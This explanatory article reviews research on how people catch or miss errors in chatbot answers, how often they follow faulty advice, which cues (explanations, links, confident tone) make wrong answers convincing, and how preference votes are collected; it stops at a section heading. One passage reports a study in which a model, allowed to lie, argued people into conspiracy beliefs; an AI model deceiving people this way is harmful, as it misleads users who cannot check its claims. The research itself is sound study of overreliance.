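Knowledge seems to help readers catch errors, but mainly when it includes the fact in question. A physician who knows a great deal of medicine can still overlook a missing warning among 18 routine messages. The studies differ in the errors, the time available and what counted as catching an error, so they can't show how much of the difference in their results is due to expertise.

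### Which errors people notice

A careful reader can catch some errors from the conversation alone, without knowing anything about the subject. For example, an answer may contradict itself, ignore a word limit or misstate something the user has just written. Other errors, such as a wrong date or an invented study, can look consistent with the rest of the conversation, and a reader can catch them only by knowing the subject or checking an outside source.

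*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes both obvious and hard-to-spot errors in AI feedback on statistics exams. In a question about dog and cat owners, the model's feedback mentioned birds and fish. Most students would notice that. They would have more trouble noticing that explanations of correlation discussed categories and measurements but left out ranked data, because students who already knew what was missing wouldn't need the explanation.

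Errors that conflict with outside facts are less visible than those that conflict with the conversation, and they are more common in ordinary use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges between people and 25 language models and found errors in 251. Of these, 157 (63%) conflicted with outside facts, 85 with what the user had written, and nine with earlier parts of the conversation.

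When people describe how they spot AI errors, they mostly mention visible ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had encountered such errors said they recognized them by their poor content. One participant said the answers "contradicted common sense". Such accounts leave out errors that nobody noticed. Another participant said they hadn't seen any errors but couldn't rule out having been affected.

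Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people detect different types of error in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw an image and a short description of one moral situation, with an AI's verdict and step-by-step reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission in some cases and left others error-free. The d′ values below come from applying the standard formula to the paper's percentages.

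| Planted error | Said there was an error | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

People who missed an error rated their trust in the AI at 3.1 out of 7, about the same as people who read reasoning without errors (3.2). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 2.0.

The invented details were things missing from the image or description, which participants had in front of them, so they could check without looking anything up. The 66% therefore can't be taken as the share of false facts that people catch in general. The statistics learners had to check facts against outside sources and reported only about 15% of errors, but they also had to report errors unprompted, while Park and colleagues asked every participant directly. Comparing the two figures can't show how much harder outside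 facts are to check, though the lower rate for outside facts is what one would expect.

Omissions are hard to spot because readers have no statement to object to. In *EduPanel*, experts similarly caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. In the moral cases, some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would make the 39% look worse than it is.

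The effect of answer length also depends on the type of error. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up with learners, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a less wordy chatbot helped people detect errors in logic. But it didn't lead them to consult other resources more, which they would need to do to catch a plausible false fact.

### Whether errors get harder to spot as models improve

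Park and colleagues also looked at mistakes that six newer models made on their own, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. The most common mistakes were omissions, the kind of error that people were worst at noticing. But the human detection rates come from errors that GPT-4V, a much older model, planted in text, so they don't show how often people would catch the newer models' mistakes.

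*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers the closest evidence on whether wrong answers become harder to detect as models improve, although the checkers were language models rather than people. In the study, 15 models checked answers that 15 models had written. Wrong answers from weaker models were easier to reject because they more often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions.

Contradictions were also the easiest errors for people to catch, so people will probably miss a larger share of a better model's wrong answers. Like people, the model checkers in *Critical or Compliant?* struggled with omissions, finding 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that described the error types raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms. A prompt specifically about omissions raised it to 90%, but also produced false alarms on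 half of the clean cases. The paper did not test whether similar prompts would help people.

Readers can miss fewer errors even when they catch a smaller share of them, if the model makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose an old model gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and readers catch 50% of them, so they miss 10. If a new model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and readers catch 30% of them, they miss 7.

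## How often people act on wrong answers

An unnoticed error does no harm until someone acts on the answer, so some experiments record what people submit after they have had the chance to consult a chatbot. People who asked for advice usually followed it, even when it was wrong. But the chatbots in these experiments were wrong far more often than current ones normally are, so the results are hard to apply to everyday use.

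### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their predictions in advance. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

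Participants with access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and an obvious but wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8%. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad and were strongly inclined to accept either.

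People followed a faulty chatbot in 79.8% of consultations, but that figure overstates the harm because many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71.0% with one that was right, and 31.5% with one that was wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, people got about 27 fewer puzzles right for every 100 on which they consulted a faulty one.

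Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

In the second experiment, just under half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot slightly less than participants without a timer (on 50% of puzzles, against 54%) and followed its faulty advice about as often (72% against 75%). Time pressure lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points with the chatbot and 14 without it. Correct answers still helped people under time pressure. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right, while people working alone solved 33%.

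The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed faulty advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
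| Accuracy when chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The paid group rejected faulty advice about twice as often as the unpaid group, without rejecting more correct advice. They were better at telling the two apart (d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3), not just more suspicious. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

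But payment and feedback improved people's unaided work even more, so the loss from using a faulty chatbot instead of working alone grew from 12 points to 19. Across all puzzles, the paid group was right 63% of the time with the chatbot and 64% without it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. The figures for working alone are less precise because each person solved only one puzzle alone.

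Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny, and they count every faulty answer that people followed as a case of it. Across all three experiments, when participants asked the chatbot and got a faulty answer, they followed it 73% of the time. But following an answer doesn't show that someone failed to think about it. These puzzles also mislead people who think about them, and some participants may have reached the same wrong answer before they opened the chatbot.

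### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people decline to use an answer they can't judge. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

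In an experiment with 310 people, those without AI withheld an answer 44% of the time. Those who could ask an AI for advice, which was always wrong, withheld an answer only 3% of the time. The drop was similar (35% to 1%) in a later experiment where the advice appeared unasked. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of questions people answered correctly fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

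The figures below, from the experiment with 843 people, show where the extra wrong answers came from. They are per 100 questions, with no money at stake.

| | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| With AI | 11 | 2 | 87 |

AI access added 47 wrong answers. About 30 of them replaced a "don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. Those 17 answers are more worrying because the participants could have answered correctly without AI.

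Giving up "I don't know" wasn't necessarily a mistake here, because participants lost no money for a wrong guess. Others in the same experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They still withheld only 8% of their answers with AI, compared with 41% without it. On these figures, people without AI lost about half a cent per question, and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Money made those with AI access somewhat more careful: they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3, and got 16% right rather than 11%.

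With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI advice and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. Answering was therefore reasonable given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the advice. They received no feedback that could have corrected them.

### Who checks and who doesn't

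Looking things up could prevent some of these mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

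For each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots, people's odds of answering correctly were about 70% higher when the chatbot was right and 30% lower when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out over all six questions, but they probably wouldn't with a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten.

Whether people checked answers seemed to depend mostly on habit. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. People were more likely to open websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely to when its answer was wrong, so they often checked answers that were correct.

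Opening more websites didn't predict higher accuracy either. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools most, so they may have been better at this kind of task to begin with.

Some participants got a "warm" version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". This version roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Warmth probably made people more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, because its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same size. Yazan and colleagues treat it as an effect on wrong answers in particular, because the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth had no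 measurable effect on accuracy.

Differences in trust aren't necessarily fixed. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 604 participants a short video that described language models as machines. The video made them less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to look for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an "artifact", such as a document, app or piece of code. In those conversations, users were more likely than in the others to spell out what they wanted, but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

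The data are correlational, so they don't show that a finished-looking product puts people off checking. People may ask for artifacts when factual accuracy matters less, as in designing a web page. They may also check the output outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out anyone who took the first reply and left. Anthropic also didn't assess whether Claude's output was right, so less checking here doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance.

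### When skipping a check makes sense

Following a source that is usually right can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of their work, adds that it is hard to know when to defer. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set the chatbot to be wrong half the time or more, and their experience of ordinary chatbots would have suggested a much lower error rate.

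Such experiments have become difficult to set up. Yazan and colleagues wanted to use questions that chatbots had answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so they had to write their own. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so trusting one of them on these questions would have been a much better choice.

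Shaw and Nave's results look quite different with a more realistic error rate. In their first experiment, a correct chatbot raised people's scores much more than a faulty one lowered them, so access would have helped on average unless the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. If it had been wrong 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. Someone who copied every answer would have solved 95%. At that error rate, people would get far more puzzles wrong by ignoring the chatbot than by trusting it too much.

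People seem to underuse good advice in some settings. In two experiments described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and used the advice less than they could have.

Whether to check an answer depends on more than the error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the trade-off in minutes. Let q be the chance that an answer contains an error, κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time it takes to fix, and c the time it costs if nobody finds it. The first minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

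q > κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and ten hours to undo if it is missed. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, so the user should check unless fewer than about one answer in 118 is wrong. The same formula works for a single lookup that always settles whether the answer is correct, with κ as the time the lookup takes. The other examples in the table are invented.

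| Question | κ (minutes) | R (minutes) | c (minutes) | Check if error rate is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is right in an argument about a film? | 2 | 0 | 5 | 40% |
| Is the restaurant open tonight? | 1 | 0 | 30 | 3.3% |
| When is the tax return due? | 3 | 0 | 300 | 1% |
| Are the figures in this report right? (Lijo) | 5 | 10 | 600 | 0.85% |

In OpenAI's test of GPT-5's reasoning version on ordinary conversations, 4.8% of responses contained a major false claim. At that rate, checking is worthwhile for everything in the table except the argument about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues' unpaid participants were answering questions about films with nothing at stake, which is when checking is least worthwhile.

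Some readers already seem to make this trade-off knowingly. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on interviews with 20 people who use AI to follow the news. They all preferred it to going directly to news publishers, although they knew its answers weren't perfect. They used chatbots for a quick idea of a topic and turned to established news outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. In a separate study, 53 interviewees liked being able to tailor the information and saw chatbots as a supplement to journalism. These samples are too small to represent news readers in general, and people may be less careful than they tell interviewers they are.

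The headline figures are much less alarming if the chatbot is rarely wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they follow a wrong answer in only four of every 100 consultations. However, people might follow wrong answers even more readily when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses decline as much when the advice is usually right.

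The wish to save time doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's paid participants had money at stake and regular feedback, and still followed 58% of the faulty answers they asked for. Checking was also easy. In the bat-and-ball problem, the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat must cost $1.10, which brings the total to $1.20. Skipping that check would save little time, although some people may have tried to check and made a mistake.

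To decide sensibly not to check, users also need a fairly good idea of the error rate, which they learn mainly by noticing errors. Lijo calculates that someone would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. In his example, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes on extra checking. The 33.5-minute loss applies when more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error. At 4.8%, the same degree of overtrust leads to a loss of about 15 minutes.

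Small error rates also add up when an AI agent carries out a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of finishing without an error is 36%. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's work, recommends checking at nearly every step once each step's reliability falls to 70%.

The person who decides whether to check an answer may not be the one who bears the consequences of a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who weighs the effort of checking against their own share of the consequences. Even a fully rational employee may check too little for the employer's purposes, and AI access can then make their work worse. In Lijo's example, if the employee bears only one of the ten hours it takes to undo an error and colleagues bear the rest, the error rate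 above which checking saves the employee time rises from 0.85% to 10%. With a chatbot that makes errors in 5% of its drafts, the employee would save time by sending every draft on unread, while their colleagues would spend an average of 27 minutes per draft undoing errors.

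## What makes a wrong answer convincing

Chatbots usually explain their answers, sometimes add links or an outline of their reasoning, and write in a more or less confident tone. Researchers have varied these features to see which ones lead people to accept wrong answers. A feature may make people more likely to accept any answer, which does more good than harm if the chatbot is usually right. It may also change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, which matters however often the chatbot is wrong. Most of the features studied so far seem mainly to make people more likely to accept any answer.

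### Explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. The participants used explanations to judge answers, looked for sources, and grew wary when ChatGPT was inconsistent. The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States.

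Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They first saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. To get the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each.

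The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's. The last two columns come from applying the standard signal detection formulas to those percentages. A higher c means a stronger tendency to accept Theta's answer.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
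| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no sources, which is why d′ is negative in the first two rows. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was usually the one people would have guessed. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

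When answers came without sources, adding an explanation mostly made people more likely to agree. It raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers almost equally for wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) and right ones (5.52). Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. A follow-up question might have exposed the error.

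Even so, based on these figures, explanations improve people's overall accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 30% of the time. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 65% to 75%.

### Sources and contradictions

When there was no explanation, links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. The links raised d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.5 and hardly changed people's general readiness to agree.

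The effect on wrong answers was smaller, about six points, when an explanation was also present. People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but accepted the most right answers when they saw both. Showing both gives better results overall if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time, which should usually be the case for simple factual questions.

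Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people rejected its answer 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they hadn't, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes against 1.1. Everyone received $3.75 regardless of how well they did.

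People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links were real and relevant, and the researchers found them generally accurate. Some participants may have opened a page without finding the sentence they needed, or looked only for something that seemed to support Theta.

Links can also make an answer look better even if nobody reads them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Judging answers this way would fail when the references are bad, and chatbots do produce bad references. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. None produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the listed papers did not exist.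 Kim and colleagues suspect that poor sources could make wrong answers more convincing, but they tested only good sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in their experiment contradicted themselves, so readers could catch the error without looking anything up. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, 73% of those with no explanation, and 70% of those with contradictory explanations. A contradiction therefore cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, but most readers still accepted the answer.

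ChatGPT happened to produce these contradictions on three questions; the researchers didn't assign them at random. People may have found the wrong answers to those questions easier to doubt even without the contradictions. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have put people off a right answer.

### Visible reasoning

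Many current models can show their reasoning before or alongside an answer, and a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how 68 people reacted to such cases by varying the quality of the reasoning but not the answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions of the response correctly answered "no", but the sound version placed Miami in Florida, while the flawed one first placed it in California and then said it lies on the Atlantic.

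People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. They also rated the information as less trustworthy when the reasoning was flawed. Visible flaws can therefore lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and rejecting a right answer for this reason is underreliance. In a case like Miami's, though, many readers would have already known the answer and could accept it without trusting the reasoning.

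Participants said they read the reasoning to check the model's logic and look for omissions. They are probably better at checking the logic, since Park and colleagues found that people miss omissions more often than contradictions. A reasoning trace that reads smoothly but skips a necessary step could therefore reassure readers who believe they have checked it.

Sun and colleagues had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so they can't tell whether showing it makes an answer more convincing. The group that had to press a button to see the reasoning accepted 88% of answers, and the group that saw it immediately accepted 89%. A third group, which saw it after a short delay, accepted 95%, but each group had only about 23 people and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also prepared the reasoning themselves and kept it to a few short paragraphs, so the study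 is weak evidence of how people read the much longer traces that some models produce.

### Assertive and complex language

Sun and colleagues also varied a single sentence at the end of the reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the model expressed certainty, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that people trusted answers more when a model wrote that it was "sure", and that they also trusted longer explanations more. A sentence about certainty is easy to notice and discount, but assertiveness can also run through a whole text, where it is harder to separate from the content.

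*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied that kind of assertiveness in models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2 and Falcon. The models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. The researchers inserted a hidden instruction about style before each request. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for simple words suited to a child or the technical language of an expert.

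Different groups of crowd workers then judged the 1,500 resulting texts. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each text contained specific types of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The third group's ratings showed that the instructions had changed the style as intended, although texts that seemed more complex also tended to seem more assertive.

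Telling a model to sound authoritative might also change how many mistakes it makes. If crowd workers marked fewer errors in assertive texts, that alone wouldn't show that the style had misled them. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and used their own counts to estimate the true rate. They measured bias as the difference between the error rate the crowd workers reported and their own.

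Crowd workers generally marked too few factual errors and too few places where a text misrepresented the material in the request. The shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

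The researchers found fewer factual errors in texts with more complex language, whereas the crowd workers found about as many as in simpler texts. Complexity would have been a useful sign of accuracy here, but the crowd workers didn't pick up on it.

Hosking and colleagues compared error rates across groups of texts, so their results don't show how assertiveness had its effect. Crowd workers may have overlooked real errors in assertive texts, or marked more correct statements as wrong in cautious ones. Either would widen the difference in error rates between the two styles. The results could therefore reflect a greater readiness to accept assertive text in general, whether right or wrong, rather than a particular tendency to accept assertive falsehoods. The researchers also acknowledge that their own error counts are an imperfect standard, because they were testing their own hypothesis.

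Style had no significant effect on how many contradictions, irrelevant passages or formatting mistakes people reported. These problems are mostly visible on the page, while a factual error takes some effort to check. Readers may rely on tone mainly where they can't easily see the problem. Repetition is an exception, because it is also visible but people still underestimated how much of it there was in assertive and complex texts.

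An earlier test in the same study suggests that people's general impression of a text can affect how accurate they judge it to be. Some crowd workers saw a response that the model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions asked people to judge facts independently of the request. They still reported more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues think that people formed an early opinion of the whole response and let it influence their answers to the specific questions.

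The crowd workers' quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This could mean that people reward an assertive style, or that better answers come across as more assertive.

A confident style doesn't persuade everyone. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment with 24 people, who generally found confident answers more credible. But some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive, especially if it couldn't back up its answer, and others thought it seemed more honest when it admitted uncertainty. Other aspects of tone also have mixed effects. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them misinformation. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, however, Pak, Rovira and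 McLaughlin found that politeness made people slightly better at detecting false answers.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the answer

Readers may also judge an answer by who they think wrote it. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people popular questions with an answer from either a person or a language model, and told half of them the source. People preferred the AI's answers overall, but the preference shrank significantly when they knew an AI had written them.

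People liked the same text less once it had a label, so they weren't judging its quality alone. Parshakov and colleagues call this a bias against AI content. Rating AI answers somewhat lower could be sensible, though, if people have learned that those answers are more likely to contain errors they can't see. The experiment compared answers by author, not by correctness, so it doesn't show whether the label made people reject more wrong answers or simply like every AI answer less. The second seems more likely, because a label that appears on all of a chatbot's answers doesn't show which ones are wrong.

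Other results suggest labels have a broad effect. In an experiment with 1,059 people by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, participants found information about nanoparticles in sunscreen more credible when it came from a scientist than from a chatbot. In a separate experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer that the chatbot's training data was uncertain did not significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information. Their existing views mattered more, which suggests that agreement with a reader's views can itself make an answer convincing.

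Labeling an answer as AI-generated changes little for chatbot users, because they already know they are talking to an AI. The label matters more when people compare a human answer with an AI one, as the programmers in the Stack Overflow study did.

### Cheap cues and costly checks

A common explanation for these results is that readers replace the hard question of whether an answer is true with the easier one of whether it comes with reasons, links or a confident tone. They can answer the easier question in a few seconds, while checking whether the answer is true may take minutes or require expertise they don't have. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that readers who lack the time or knowledge to judge the content of an explanation rely on superficial signs such as fluency, and that language models almost always write fluently.

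Relying on such signs helps whenever they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a reader trusts those that come with a clear explanation. The table compares an adviser who struggles to explain wrong answers clearly with one who can explain any answer clearly.

| | Adviser who struggles to explain wrong answers | Adviser who can explain anything |
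| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers explained clearly | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers explained clearly | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Share of clearly explained answers that are right | 92% | 80% |

A clear explanation from the first adviser is good evidence that the answer is right. An equally clear one from the second gives the reader no reason to move from 80%, but someone used to the first adviser will think the answer is much more likely to be right than it is. ChatGPT was close to the second type in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where participants thought it justified right and wrong answers equally well.

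Contradictions are a better cue because a model is less likely to contradict itself when explaining a correct answer. They appeared in three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of its 12 for right ones, so a reader who spotted one could safely have rejected the answer. But with a chatbot that was right half the time, finding no contradiction raised the chance that an explained answer was right only from 50% to 57%. A cue can also mislead, as caution did for the crowd workers who marked more errors in texts that contained fewer.

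The experiments support this account but don't fully establish it. They show that people's judgements change with features that have little to do with accuracy, but they don't show what people were thinking. Readers also respond to content to some extent, since contradictions and bad reasoning affected their judgements. Even someone who reads an explanation carefully, rather than judging it by its style, can be persuaded by a plausible fact that they have no way of recognising as false. Advice to read more carefully would not help that person, but a good source might.

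The same problem arises when a model is used to mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People who heard the case for the theory also found the model more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it did.

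Debunking did have some advantages. It produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments. The researchers weakened those arguments most directly by telling the model to use only accurate information. This made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, because it could no longer invent evidence when the facts didn't support them.

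## How preferences are collected and turned into scores

Companies and researchers collect preferences from paid annotators, public voting sites and people using chat products. They usually ask which of two answers is better, and usually nobody checks the facts in those answers before the choice is counted. An AI company can therefore use a preference for a wrong answer to rank models or train new ones.

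### Paid annotators

Developers often recruit annotators through platforms such as Prolific and give them written instructions. In some tasks, annotators choose the better answer and rate how much better it is.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, describes one such procedure. Participants earned $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. They saw queries from their own ChatGPT history, each with two new answers. The researchers asked which answer they would prefer to receive overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each person received 15 pairs, which left about two minutes per pair, enough to read both answers but rarely enough to check their factual claims.

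The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Such checks can catch people who click at random, but not people who read carefully and prefer a wrong answer.

Instructions often use broad terms such as "helpful", which leave annotators to decide how much correctness matters. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Two annotators could therefore notice the same error and still vote differently.

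### Public voting sites

The best-known voting site is Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which later became LMArena. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors compare AI models. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It gives voters no guidelines on what makes an answer better, because the researchers thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply the same ones. There is no set time for a vote.

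Voting is unpaid and optional, and Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflect people's decisions to use Arena and to vote. Someone who can't tell which answer is right may leave without voting, which would make the remaining votes more reliable, but someone who finds a wrong answer convincing has no such reason to skip voting.

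In 2024, Arena's safeguards included bot detection, daily vote limits for each IP address and a search for users with unusual voting patterns. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) observe in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that these measures do more to remove bots than to separate careful votes from careless ones.

The French government backs a similar site, Compar:IA, which has collected about 137,000 votes that favour one answer over the other. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of those votes, stresses that rankings based on such votes measure preference and don't directly measure factual accuracy.

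### Choices inside products

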